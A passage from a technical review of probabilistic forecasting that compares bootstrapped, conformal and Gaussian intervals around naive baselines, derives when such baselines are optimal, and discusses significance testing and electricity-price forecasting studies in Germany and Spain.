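In each column, the two forecasts that keep the mean error rank either both above or both below the two that do not. The treatment of bias can therefore matter more than the choice between a normal distribution and the actual errors. But the order reverses between the columns, so one outcome is not enough to tell which method is better.

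### The conformal interval

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past errors to set intervals around any forecast. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, reserves part of the data for training a model and takes errors from the rest. A naive forecast can use every error. Manokhin (2026), in *Report the Floor*, wraps naive forecasts in the standard split conformal interval:

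1. Take the absolute values of the $n$ past errors and sort them.
2. Find the one at rank $r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Add it to the forecast and subtract it from the forecast. If $r$ is greater than $n$, the interval is infinite.

In the quarterly example the sorted absolute errors are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 16. For an 80% interval the rank is $9 \times 0.8 = 7.2$, rounded up to 8, so the interval is 25 ± 16, or 9 to 41. For a 90% interval the rank is 9, but there are only eight errors, so the interval is infinite.

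The $n+1$ counts the next error along with the $n$ past ones. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines errors as exchangeable if they have the same joint distribution in every order, as independent draws from one distribution do. If all $n+1$ absolute errors are exchangeable and there are no ties, the next error is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks. It is therefore no larger than the $r$-th smallest past error with probability $r/(n+1)$, and the rule picks the smallest $r$ for which this probability is at least $1-\alpha$.

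With eight errors, the available coverage probabilities are far apart. Rank 8 gives 89% and rank 7 gives 78%, just short of the 80% target. Rank 7 would have produced the interval from 20 to 30, which misses the actual sales of 31 but is so much narrower that its interval score is still better, at 20 compared with 32 for rank 8.

The coverage is also an average over all the calibration windows the forecaster might have had. If errors are independent, the interval set by the largest of eight absolute errors covers 89% of outcomes on average, but in one window out of ten it covers less than 75%.

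Manokhin uses the one-step interval at every horizon without widening it. If the changes in a series are uncorrelated and normal, a 90% one-step interval around the random-walk forecast covers only 59% of outcomes four steps ahead. Building the four-step interval from absolute four-step errors would avoid this.

### How much coverage dependence can cost

Errors in a time series are rarely exchangeable, because large errors tend to follow large errors. A naive forecast can also make errors dependent when the noise in the data is independent. In the series with a fixed weekly pattern, this Monday's noise is added to this Monday's error and subtracted from next Monday's, which gives the two errors a correlation of −0.5.

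Still, the coverage of conformal intervals is often close to the target. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, proved that it stays close if the data are stationary and β-mixing, which means that stretches of the series far enough apart are almost independent. Many standard time series models meet this condition. If dependence becomes negligible after $\tau$ steps, the loss of coverage is at most of order $\sqrt{\tau/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

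Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, noticed that the loss in a simulation shrank faster, in proportion to $\tau/n$, and proved a bound that matches. They also allow forecasts that use past values. For a naive forecast with $n$ past errors, their result is

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1} + \bar\Psi_\tau\right\}.$$

The switch coefficient $\bar\Psi_\tau$ measures how far the errors are from exchangeable. Deleting $\tau$ consecutive errors leaves an early block and a late block. The coefficient compares the joint distribution of the blocks in their original order with the distribution when a late block comes first. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, averaged over positions of the deletion. For exchangeable errors it is zero even when $\tau = 0$,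 and the usual guarantee returns.

In the weekly example, errors more than seven days apart are independent, so the switch coefficient is zero at $\tau = 7$. With 365 errors, the loss of coverage is at most 7/366, or 1.9 percentage points, so a 90% interval covers at least 88.1% of outcomes. With only 28 errors, the bound is 24 points, which is too loose to be useful.

Barber and Pananjady also showed that the bound cannot be improved much in general. They constructed stationary series for which the coverage of a 90% interval falls below its target by at least 22.5% of the maximum shortfall allowed by the β-mixing version of the bound. A similar bound limits how far coverage can exceed the target.

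These results give little protection when the distribution of errors changes. If volatility doubled last month, moving the late errors to the front changes the joint distribution a lot, and the switch coefficient is large. In simulations with sudden changes and gradual drift, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) found that standard conformal methods lost substantial coverage, while versions that give recent data more weight stayed closer to the target. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) describes other methods, such as EnbPI and SPCI, that directly use the dependence of errors on earlier ones.

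Even without such changes, the guarantee holds only on average across easy and hard conditions. Oliveira and colleagues extend their result to intervals that use only errors from the same condition, such as weekends. The possible loss of coverage is larger for rarer conditions, because fewer errors are available.

### Historical simulation

Energy forecasters use signed errors under the name historical simulation, which Uniejewski and Ziel (2025) define in *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* as the point forecast plus an empirical quantile of its past errors. For a naive forecast one step ahead, this is the same as the bootstrapped naive forecast with infinitely many draws. They applied it to forecasts of electricity demand, wind and solar power, using about a year of errors for each hour of the day.

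They compare it with conformal prediction, treating the two ends of each interval as a pair of quantiles. For example, the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are the forecast minus and plus the 0.9 quantile of the absolute errors. Lipiecki and colleagues note that this works only if errors are symmetric. Without symmetry, a conformal interval can still have the right coverage, but its ends are at the wrong quantile levels.

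In the quarterly example, the conformal quantiles describe a distribution with half its probability on the values $25 + |e_i|$ and half on $25 - |e_i|$. Its CRPS is 4.04 for sales of 31 and 1.79 for sales of 22. These scores are fairly close to those of the zero-mean Gaussian, which is also centred on 25.

Uniejewski and Ziel omit the $n+1$ correction. With 364 errors, it would move the 90% interval only from the 328th absolute error to the 329th. Whether the method keeps the signs of the errors matters far more with that many errors.

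### Skewed errors

Prices that occasionally spike produce errors with a long upper tail. As a simple model, suppose that errors follow an exponential distribution, shifted to have mean zero and standard deviation 1, so that no error is below −1. Given unlimited data, the three methods would produce these 90% intervals around the forecast:

| Method | Interval | Outcomes below | Outcomes above | Expected interval score (lower is better) |
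|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped | −0.95 to 2.00 | 5% | 5% | 3.97 |
| Conformal | −1.30 to 1.30 | 0% | 10% | 4.61 |
| Gaussian | −1.64 to 1.64 | 0% | 7.1% | 4.71 |

The conformal interval is the narrowest and covers exactly 90% of outcomes, but all the outcomes it misses are above it. A shop that used its upper end as the 0.95 quantile of demand would run out twice as often as planned. The Gaussian interval covers more than 90% of outcomes, but too many still fall above it. Manokhin suggests that an asymmetric conformal interval may suit skewed data better. If each end were set from the signed errors, the conformal interval would be nearly the same as the bootstrapped one.

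### Heavy tails

When very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, the Gaussian interval can be too wide at one level and too narrow at another. Suppose errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and heavy-tailed. Even with the correct standard deviation, the 90% Gaussian interval covers 93.5% of outcomes, while the 99% interval covers only 97.9%. The 99.9% interval misses about 1.1% of outcomes, eleven times as many as it should. Bootstrapped and conformal intervals would approach the right width as the record grew.

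Large errors also make $\hat\sigma$ unstable, because it depends on their squares. The firm's one error of 16 contributes 256 of the 321 in the sum of squared errors, and without it the root mean square would fall from 6.33 to 3.05.

Gardner avoided the normal assumption by using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any distribution with a given variance can produce values far from its mean. A 95% interval then extends 4.47 standard deviations either way, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. On 111 series from a forecasting competition, these intervals covered 95.8% of later observations. Gardner computed the variances from fitted errors, which probably explains why the intervals did not cover more. For a naive forecast, the same multiplier would usually be too large.

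### Few errors and extreme quantiles

With few errors, an assumption about the shape of the error distribution can help. If 50 errors are normal with mean zero, the standard error of the estimated 0.9 quantile is $0.24\,\sigma$ for the bootstrapped forecast, about $0.16\,\sigma$ for the conformal one and about $0.13\,\sigma$ for the Gaussian. The conformal estimate is more precise than the bootstrapped one because each absolute error provides information about both tails.

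A very short record is a problem for the Gaussian forecast too. With eight normal errors, the estimate of $\sigma$ is so uncertain that a 90% interval covers only 86% of outcomes on average. Replacing the normal multiplier of 1.64 with 1.86, from Student's t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, raises the average coverage to 90% if the errors are normal with mean zero.

A conformal interval with coverage $1 - \alpha$ is finite only if there are at least $1/\alpha - 1$ past errors. A 95% interval needs 19, a 99% interval needs 99, and a 99.9% interval needs 999, or almost three years of daily data. With fewer errors the interval is infinite, which at least makes the shortage obvious. The bootstrapped forecast stops at the largest past error, with no sign that the record is too short. The Gaussian forecast is finite at any level, but far into the tail it depends almost entirely on the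 assumption of normality.

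## When a resampled naive forecast cannot be beaten, and how much can be gained when it can

For some series, no method can improve on a bootstrapped naive forecast except by luck. According to *Low-hanging fruit*, the seasonal naive point forecast is optimal when each value equals the value one season earlier plus random noise. If the noise terms are also independent and come from the same distribution, the result extends to the whole predictive distribution. For other series, we can use algebra to work out how much a better forecast could gain.

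### Why the baseline can be optimal

Suppose that $y_t = y_{t-m} + \varepsilon_t$, where the noise terms $\varepsilon_t$ are independent draws from a distribution with cumulative distribution function $G$. For horizons up to one season, the argument runs as follows:

1. The forecast $\hat y$ is the value one season earlier, so its error will be the next noise term. The true distribution of the outcome is therefore $G(z - \hat y)$.
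2. Each past error is a past noise term, so the $k$ errors in the calibration window are independent draws from $G$.
3. As $k$ grows, the share of errors below any threshold approaches the probability under $G$, and the bootstrapped forecast approaches the true distribution.
4. The CRPS is strictly proper, so no forecast has a lower expected CRPS than the true distribution.

The cost of having only $k$ errors is easy to calculate. At each threshold, the share of errors below it has variance $G(1-G)/k$ around the true probability. The expected squared gap in the CRPS is then $G(1-G)$, which even the true distribution incurs, plus this variance. Adding up over all thresholds gives

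$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{bootstrapped}} = \left(1 + \frac1k\right) \mathbb E\,\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{ideal}} .$$

The excess is 12.5% with eight errors, 2% with 50 and 0.3% with 365. Scoring a limited number of random draws adds a similar penalty, about 1% for 100 draws. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) describes an adjusted formula that removes this second penalty if the draws are independent.

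The result applies only to methods that use the same information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that additional information, used correctly, lowers the expected score unless the outcome is independent of it given what the forecaster already knows. In this series, anything that helps predict the noise can improve the forecast, although older values cannot.

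A resampled naive forecast is close to optimal for exchange rates, because their changes are hard to predict. *TinyCast* (2026) reports that a forecasting model pretrained on many series made better point forecasts than seasonal naive on 90 of the 97 configurations in one benchmark, but that its error on exchange rates in another benchmark was 8.5% higher than the naive forecast's.

### When values return towards their mean

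Many series return towards a typical level. Measure each value from its long-run mean, and suppose that

$$y_t = \varphi\, y_{t-m} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad 0 \le \varphi < 1,$$

where the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share $\varphi$ of last season's deviation carries over. The ideal forecast is a normal distribution around $\varphi\, y_{t-m}$, with an expected CRPS of $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$.

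The naive forecast repeats all of $y_{t-m}$, so its error is $\varepsilon_t - (1-\varphi)\,y_{t-m}$. The variance of the series is $\sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$, and the new noise is independent of the old value, so the two parts of the error variance add up:

$$\sigma^2 + (1-\varphi)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}\right) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{1+\varphi} .$$

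With enough past errors, the bootstrapped forecast becomes a normal distribution with this variance. Its expected CRPS is its standard deviation divided by $\sqrt\pi$, and dividing the ideal CRPS by it gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{ideal}}}{\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{naive}}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi}{2}} .$$

A method that uses only the past of the series can therefore gain at most 2.5% when $\varphi = 0.9$, 13% when $\varphi = 0.5$ and 29% when $\varphi = 0$. The same ratio applies to the root mean square error of the point forecasts.

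Measurements near both ends of the range agree with the formula. *Too Rare to Learn* (2026), a paper on forecasting the Bay of Bengal, found a best $\varphi$ of 0.97 one day ahead. Using it instead of repeating the last value improved the skill score by 0.010, close to the formula's 0.008. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) reports that at long horizons, where today's weather has little influence, the error of repeating the last value levels off at $\sqrt2$ times the error of the long-run average. That corresponds to the 29% gain at $\varphi = 0$. For dissolved nitrogen at 425 marine stations, *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT* (2026) found that seasonal averages had a mean absolute error 26% to 36% lower than the last measurement did. The higher figures are probably because the last measurement often came from a different time of year.

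A skill score of 2% can thus be nearly the best possible. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States*, recommend dividing a method's improvement by the improvement the best possible forecast would achieve. At $\varphi = 0.9$, a skill score of 2% is 80% of what is possible. In practice nobody knows the lowest possible error, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from how quickly two runs of a weather model diverge when their starting conditions differ slightly.

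### Averaging several seasons

When $\varphi$ is near 0, much of the naive error comes from repeating last season's noise. Averaging the last $K$ seasons reduces that noise. At $\varphi = 0$ the average has variance $\sigma^2/K$, so the forecast error has variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/K)$ instead of $2\sigma^2$. Averaging four seasons lowers the CRPS by 21% and averaging seven lowers it by 24%, out of a possible 29%. The forecaster then resamples the past errors of the average, and still has nothing to train.

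The table shows how the CRPS changes relative to the bootstrapped naive forecast, if each method has enough past errors.

| $\varphi$ | Ideal forecast | Average of four seasons | Long-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5% lower | 29% higher | 124% higher |
| 0.5 | 13% lower | 2% higher | the same |
| 0 | 29% lower | 21% lower | 29% lower |

Averaging makes forecasts much worse when deviations persist, because it mixes in outdated values. But when they do not persist, comparing a complex method only with the last season makes it look much better than it is. If a neural network learns only to predict the long-run mean at $\varphi = 0$, its skill is 29% against the naive forecast, 11% against the four-season average, and zero against the mean.

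Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, pointed out that a blend of the last value and the long-run mean is more accurate than either, and that meteorologists had known this for about 30 years with little effect on practice. In the model above, the best blend puts weight $\varphi$ on the last value and $1 - \varphi$ on the mean, and it is the ideal point forecast. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, recommend trying all the available naive methods and using the most accurate one as the reference.

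The measured gain also depends on which of the two naive forecasts is the baseline. In *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial series, repeating the last value gave a CRPS 29% higher than repeating the last season. A method no better than repeating the last season would therefore show 23% skill against repeating the last value.

### When only the spread changes

Knowing how volatile the next period will be can improve the forecast even if its centre stays the same. Suppose that the errors are normal with mean zero, and that their standard deviation is 1 or 3 with equal chance each time. A forecaster who knows which applies has an expected CRPS of $1/\sqrt\pi$ or $3/\sqrt\pi$, with an average of

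$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi} + \frac{3}{\sqrt\pi}\right) = 1.128 .$$

The bootstrapped forecast mixes the two kinds of error. Its expected CRPS is half the average distance between two independent draws from the mixture. The difference between two draws is normal, with variance $1+1 = 2$ if both are quiet, $9+9 = 18$ if both are volatile, and $1+9 = 10$ otherwise. The mean absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

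$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\left(\frac14\sqrt2 + \frac14\sqrt{18} + \frac12\sqrt{10}\right) = 1.195 .$$

Perfect knowledge of the volatility therefore lowers the CRPS by only 5.6%, even though the mixture's 90% interval has the same uneven coverage across quiet and volatile hours as the pooled interval. The gain is small because the CRPS averages over all quantile levels, and the quantiles near the centre hardly move when the spread changes. The interval score of the 90% interval depends only on its two ends, and it falls by 22%, from 10.5 to 8.3. So a small gain in CRPS can come with a large improvement for someone who needs the tails.

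The average CRPS also depends mostly on volatile periods, which contribute three-quarters of the ideal forecaster's total here. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) treats this dependence on scale as a problem and compares the CRPS with a score designed to avoid it.

If nobody can tell in advance which standard deviation applies, the errors are independent draws from the mixture, and the bootstrapped forecast is optimal again. Volatility models can help with share prices because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days.

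### Where a gain can come from

A method can beat the bootstrapped naive forecast in five main ways:

- Outside information, such as a wind forecast for electricity prices, can predict part of the noise. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives an example in which a waiting time is the sum of three independent parts. A forecaster who knows none of them has an expected CRPS of 1.35. Knowing one part lowers it to 0.94, and knowing two lowers it to 0.50, although all three forecasts are calibrated.
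- A better centre can come from older values, as in the averaging example, or from more recent ones. Voyant, Banes and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes*, blend the latest value with the value one cycle earlier, with weights calculated from past correlations. In tests that included 68 solar measurement stations, this was more accurate than repeating the latest value, especially several hours ahead.
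- A changing spread can be predictable from recent errors, the season or the time of day.
- A trend moves the whole distribution, and a baseline with centred errors leaves it out. If growth per season is half the standard deviation of the noise, this raises the CRPS by 12%.
- Pooling across series helps when each has a short record. With eight errors the bootstrapped forecast is 12.5% worse than the ideal even in the optimal case, and similar series can supply the missing data. In *QuitoBench* (2026), errors on hard-to-forecast series were about 1.8 times as large as on easier ones for models pretrained on many series, and 2.3 times as large for networks trained on the task itself.

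### How estimation error uses up a gain

The formulas above assume that the competing method knows $\varphi$ or the volatility. In practice it has to estimate them. If a regression estimates $p$ coefficients from $n$ observations, the variance of its forecast error rises from $\sigma^2$ to roughly $\sigma^2(1 + p/n)$. Setting this equal to the naive error variance, $2\sigma^2/(1+\varphi)$, gives the number of observations at which the two methods break even:

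$$n \approx p\,\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi} .$$

At $\varphi = 0.9$ this is 19 observations per coefficient, so a regression with ten coefficients needs about 190 to match the naive forecast. At $\varphi = 0.5$ the same regression needs about 30.

Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, use such a break-even point in a simulation. One forecaster always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average of recent values. The true mean is not zero, so the second forecaster has the better model, but the mean is so small that the error from estimating it cancels the gain in accuracy. For one-step forecasts with a window of 25 values, the two forecasters are equally accurate when the mean is a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise.

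### Separating a gain from chance

Even a useless method will sometimes beat the baseline on a particular test set. The Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. For each of $P$ forecasts, calculate the difference in loss,

$$d_t = \mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{naive},t} - \mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{method},t},$$

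and divide the average difference $\bar d$ by its standard error:

$$\mathrm{DM} = \sqrt P\;\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma_d} .$$

If the two methods have the same expected loss, this statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* stresses that it compares forecasts, not models. Estimation error therefore counts against a method.

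The test compares both methods on the same outcomes, so an unusually hard day raises both losses and largely cancels out of the difference. In the volatility example, the standard deviation is more than 1 for individual scores but only 0.20 for the paired differences. Detecting the 5.6% gain with 80% probability takes about 70 pairs of forecasts. If the two methods had forecast different periods, it would take about 4,500 forecasts from each.

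The standard error also has to account for correlation between the differences. Forecasts several steps ahead overlap, so a single shock can affect many of them. For horizon $h$, the original test estimates the variance as

$$\hat\sigma_d^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1} \hat\gamma_j ,$$

where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ steps apart. This estimate is unreliable in short samples. With 75 forecasts made 12 steps ahead, Shin and Schor found that the test declared a difference between equally good forecasters 16% of the time instead of 5%. A standard small-sample correction reduced this to 11%. Including covariances over a longer range and using stricter critical values brought it down to 5%.

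The choice of test version can change the conclusion. Over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, a survey of professional forecasters predicted current-quarter US output growth more accurately than a no-change forecast did. The difference is statistically significant under the original version, which gives a statistic of 2.79 against a critical value of 1.96, but not under the stricter version, which gives 2.26 against a critical value of 2.64.

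*SynForecast* (2026), which tests methods on artificial series, reports paired standard errors for the same reason. On daily series with a long history, a neural network beat the best statistical method by 0.055 in scaled absolute error, with a standard error of 0.032. That lead is only 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. On monthly and quarterly series, a classical statistical method led by at least 0.20, with standard errors of at most 0.015.

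A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two sets of neural networks with the random-walk forecast over 966 days of the S&P 500 share index. The naive forecast had the lower error in both comparisons, but neither difference was significant (test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15), and the paper concludes that the test lacked the power to detect a meaningful difference. Comparing forecasts of the tails requires even longer records, because *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) argues that the effective sample size is the number of outcomes beyond the forecast limit. A 99% interval should miss only about ten outcomes in 966 days.

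## Electricity prices in Germany and Spain

Tomorrow's electricity price depends on things that can't be inferred from past prices, such as how hard the wind will blow. A method that uses such information should therefore beat a naive forecast by a wide margin, and several studies since 2022 have measured that margin. They report the average pinball loss over 99 percentiles, which is about half the CRPS, in euros per megawatt-hour.

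### The auction and the similar-day rule

The main spot market for electricity in Germany is a day-ahead auction. At noon, buyers and sellers trade electricity for all 24 hours of the following day, and each hour gets a single price for everyone. A bidder therefore must forecast 24 prices at about 11:30, all from the same information. Prices can be negative, and on 2 July 2023 a German price fell to −500 euros, the lowest the auction allowed.

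The usual benchmark in this field is the similar-day rule. For day $d$ and hour $h$ it forecasts

$$\hat p_{d,h} = \begin{cases} p_{d-7,h} & \text{if } d \text{ is a Monday, Saturday or Sunday}, \\ p_{d-1,h} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To forecast a Saturday, the rule copies the previous Saturday's prices, because Friday is a working day and has a different pattern of demand. To forecast a Wednesday, it copies Tuesday's prices. The forecaster knows all 24 of these prices when making the forecast on Tuesday morning, because Monday's auction set them.

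The rule combines two seasonal naive forecasts, one with a daily season and one with a weekly season. Its errors are price changes over one day from Tuesday to Friday and over seven days from Saturday to Monday. Marcjasz et al. and Lipiecki et al. pool both kinds. If prices change more over a week than over a day, the pooled intervals are too narrow from Saturday to Monday and too wide from Tuesday to Friday. A four-year record has 832 one-day errors and 624 seven-day errors for each hour, so a forecaster could easily separate the two kinds.

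### Accurate coverage and a poor score

Marcjasz and colleagues tested a bootstrapped naive forecast on German prices over 554 days, from 27 June 2019 to the end of 2020. They calibrated it on the most recent 1,456 days, about four years. When resampling, they drew all 24 errors from a past day together.

They compared it with regressions and with neural networks that output a whole distribution for each hour. Some networks used a normal distribution, and others used Johnson's SU distribution, which has separate parameters for location, spread, skewness and tail weight. Each final forecast combined four networks by averaging either their quantiles or their probabilities.

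For each hour of the day, the paper also applies the Kupiec test, which checks whether the share of outcomes inside an interval differs from the stated share by more than chance would explain. A forecast can pass at most 24 times, once for each hour.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Average pinball loss | Hours passed, 50% interval | Hours passed, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped naive | 9.336 | 3.585 | 21 | 23 |
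| Regression | 4.161 | 1.575 | 10 | 8 |
| Normal networks, quantiles averaged | 3.670 | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| Johnson's SU networks, quantiles averaged | 3.564 | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |
| Johnson's SU networks, probabilities averaged | 3.542 | 1.304 | 1 | 4 |

The best network's loss was 64% lower than the naive forecast's, but the naive forecast passed the coverage test more often than any other method. At the 5% significance level, a perfectly calibrated forecast would fail the test by chance in about one of the 24 hours, so no method can be expected to pass in more than about 23.

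These results are compatible because the Kupiec test ignores the width of the intervals. Like the climatological forecaster in the weather simulation, a naive forecast can have large errors and still cover the right share of outcomes if its intervals are wide enough to reflect them. If its errors had a distribution of the same shape as the network's, its intervals would have to be about 2.8 times as wide as the network's, which is the ratio of the two losses.

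By contrast, the networks' errors were small, but their estimates of those errors were slightly off, which affects the result of the Kupiec test much more than the pinball loss. With 554 days, a 90% interval passes the test if it covers between roughly 87.4% and 92.4% of outcomes. If the errors are normal and a forecaster's distribution has the right centre but is 10% too narrow, its 90% interval covers 86% of outcomes and will usually fail, but its expected CRPS is only 0.3% higher than with the correct spread.

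The two averages of Johnson's SU networks combine the same four networks, and their losses differ by less than half a percent. At the 90% level, however, the average of quantiles passes for 13 hours of the day and the average of probabilities for only four. Averaging probabilities produces wider distributions than averaging quantiles, so the intervals that failed more often were probably too wide.

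The naive forecast's good coverage also depended on stable volatility. In 2021, the loss of a Gaussian naive forecast was about 2.7 times its 2019–20 level. If the errors were normal and their spread had grown by the same factor, a 90% interval based only on the earlier errors would have covered about 46% of outcomes.

Another bootstrap had much worse coverage over the same 554 days. Baruník and Hanus (2023), in *Learning Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, also used the similar-day rule, but their 50%, 90% and 98% intervals covered only 35%, 70% and 79% of prices. The mean absolute error was 9.256, almost the same as in the earlier study, so the difference must lie mainly in the errors they resampled. Their paper describes these as "the errors for one day" and gives no calibration window. If they drew from the 24 errors of a single day, poor coverage would be expected,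 because errors within a day mostly have the same sign.

Their average loss was nevertheless 3.341, 7% lower than that of the bootstrap with accurate coverage. Making the intervals too narrow by a constant factor would have raised the loss. The paper does not explain the lower figure, which shows that "bootstrapped naive" can refer to quite different forecasts.

### Bootstrapped and Gaussian errors compared

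Two years later the same economists published a direct comparison of bootstrapped and Gaussian errors around the similar-day forecast. *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (Hanus and Baruník, 2025) extended the test to the end of 2023, so the test period includes the energy crisis that began in 2021 and the first two years of the full-scale war in Ukraine.

They also separately scored the 20 outer percentiles (1 to 10 and 90 to 99), which matter most for managing risk. The last two rows of the table show the average loss for the 79 central percentiles, calculated by subtracting the outer percentiles' losses from the total.

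| Average pinball loss | 2019–20 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, all percentiles | 3.647 | 10.457 | 23.869 | 10.569 |
| Gaussian, all percentiles | 3.550 | 9.494 | 25.346 | 12.078 |
| Bootstrapped, outer percentiles | 1.743 | 6.252 | 12.552 | 5.111 |
| Gaussian, outer percentiles | 1.729 | 4.804 | 11.334 | 5.786 |
| Bootstrapped, central percentiles | 4.13 | 11.52 | 26.73 | 11.95 |
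| Gaussian, central percentiles | 4.01 | 10.68 | 28.89 | 13.67 |

The bootstrapped forecast's overall loss was 3% higher than the Gaussian forecast's in 2019–20 and 10% higher in 2021, then 6% lower in 2022 and 12% lower in 2023. In the tails, it was 30% worse in 2021 and still 11% worse in 2022. It was better in both the centre and the tails only in 2023.

These differences are small compared with the gap to the better methods, but they affect skill scores. The best regression in the study had a loss of 4.422 in 2023, which gives it a skill of 58% against the bootstrapped naive forecast and 63% against the Gaussian one. In 2021, skill was higher against the bootstrapped forecast (60%) than against the Gaussian one (56%).

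### Whether the shape of the errors explains the difference

These differences may be due to the normal distribution, but possibly also to different calibration windows. Electricity prices have spikes, and in the study by Marcjasz and colleagues, the root mean square error of the naive forecast was 1.54 times its mean absolute error, whereas normal errors would give a ratio of 1.25. The Gaussian version estimates its spread from the last 182 days. Hanus and Baruník state no window for the bootstrapped version and again mention only the errors "for a given day".

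Other experiments in the same market change one thing at a time, so they give an idea of how much the distribution's shape can matter. Lipiecki and colleagues put Gaussian and conformal distributions around regression forecasts, using the same four calibration windows for both. Over four periods in Germany and four in Spain, the conformal loss ranged from 2.8% lower to 1.0% higher than the Gaussian loss. For the outer percentiles, it ranged from 5% lower to 3% higher.

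A conformal interval is symmetric, so this comparison leaves out skewness. Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, compared conformal prediction with historical simulation, which keeps the signs of the errors. With the same point forecasts and 364-day window, the losses of the two methods differed by at most about half a percent in each of five years.

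Changing the window had a larger effect. Lipiecki and colleagues compared a Gaussian naive forecast based on 182 days with one that averaged the distributions from windows of 28, 56, 91 and 182 days:

| | 2019–20 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 182 days | 3.548 | 9.494 | 25.346 | 12.078 |
| Germany, four windows | 3.488 | 9.322 | 25.064 | 11.464 |
| Spain, 182 days | 2.110 | 7.373 | 12.553 | 8.999 |
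| Spain, four windows | 2.065 | 7.201 | 12.287 | 8.806 |

Using four windows lowered the loss every time, by 1% to 5%, and all eight differences were statistically significant. For the outer percentiles, the reduction was between 3% and 11%. (Averaging several normal distributions also makes the tails somewhat heavier, so a small part of this gain may come from shape.)

The shape of the errors therefore seems to matter too little to explain differences of 10% or 12%, although the errors of a naive forecast may be further from normal than those of a regression. A long calibration window for the bootstrap is a more plausible cause, but this is an inference. Marcjasz and colleagues, whose method Hanus and Baruník cite, used a four-year window.

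The results for 2021 fit this explanation well. With a four-year window, the bootstrap would have drawn most of its 2021 errors from calmer times, so its distribution would have been too narrow. If errors are normally distributed and the forecaster uses half the correct spread, the average loss rises by 8% over all percentiles and by 47% over the 20 outer ones. Hanus and Baruník found differences of 10% and 30%, also concentrated in the tails.

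The results for 2023 also fit this explanation, because prices had become calmer. At the start of that year, the 182-day window contained only errors from the second half of 2022, which made the Gaussian distribution too wide. A four-year window would have diluted those errors with errors from before the crisis.

In 2022, the bootstrap's central percentiles scored 7% better than the Gaussian ones, which the length of the window cannot fully explain. Volatility was still far above its earlier level, so a bootstrap with old errors should again have been too narrow, which raises the loss in the centre as well as in the tails.

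The loss depends partly on how the bootstrap is constructed. For the 554 days up to the end of 2020, Marcjasz and colleagues reported a loss of 3.585, and the two versions of the study by Hanus and Baruník reported 3.341 and 3.647. The gap between the two versions is 9%, three times the gap between bootstrapped and Gaussian errors in that period. For the Gaussian forecast, Hanus and Baruník followed the code of Lipiecki and colleagues and got 3.550, compared with 3.548 in the original.

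*PostForecasts.jl* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2025) describes a package that turns any series of point forecasts into quantiles. The user can switch between historical simulation, a normal distribution with mean zero and a normal distribution with an estimated mean by changing one keyword. Running all three on the similar-day forecast with a 182-day window would separate the effects of shape and bias from the effect of the window.

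### How much comes from a better centre

The choice of error distribution changes the naive forecast's loss by around a tenth, while the best methods cut it by more than half. Results from Lipiecki and colleagues can be used to find where that larger gain comes from. They used Gaussian errors around both the similar-day forecast and a regression, with the same four calibration windows, so the two probabilistic forecasts differ mainly in their point forecasts.

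The regression has about 250 inputs for each hour. They include the prices of all 24 hours one, two, three and seven days earlier, the latest prices of gas, coal, oil and carbon permits, and official forecasts of electricity demand and of wind and solar generation for the coming day. The estimation method, called the lasso, shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, because a regression with so many inputs would otherwise fit noise. The final point forecast averages the forecasts of regressions trained on 56, 84, 1,092 and 1,456 days.

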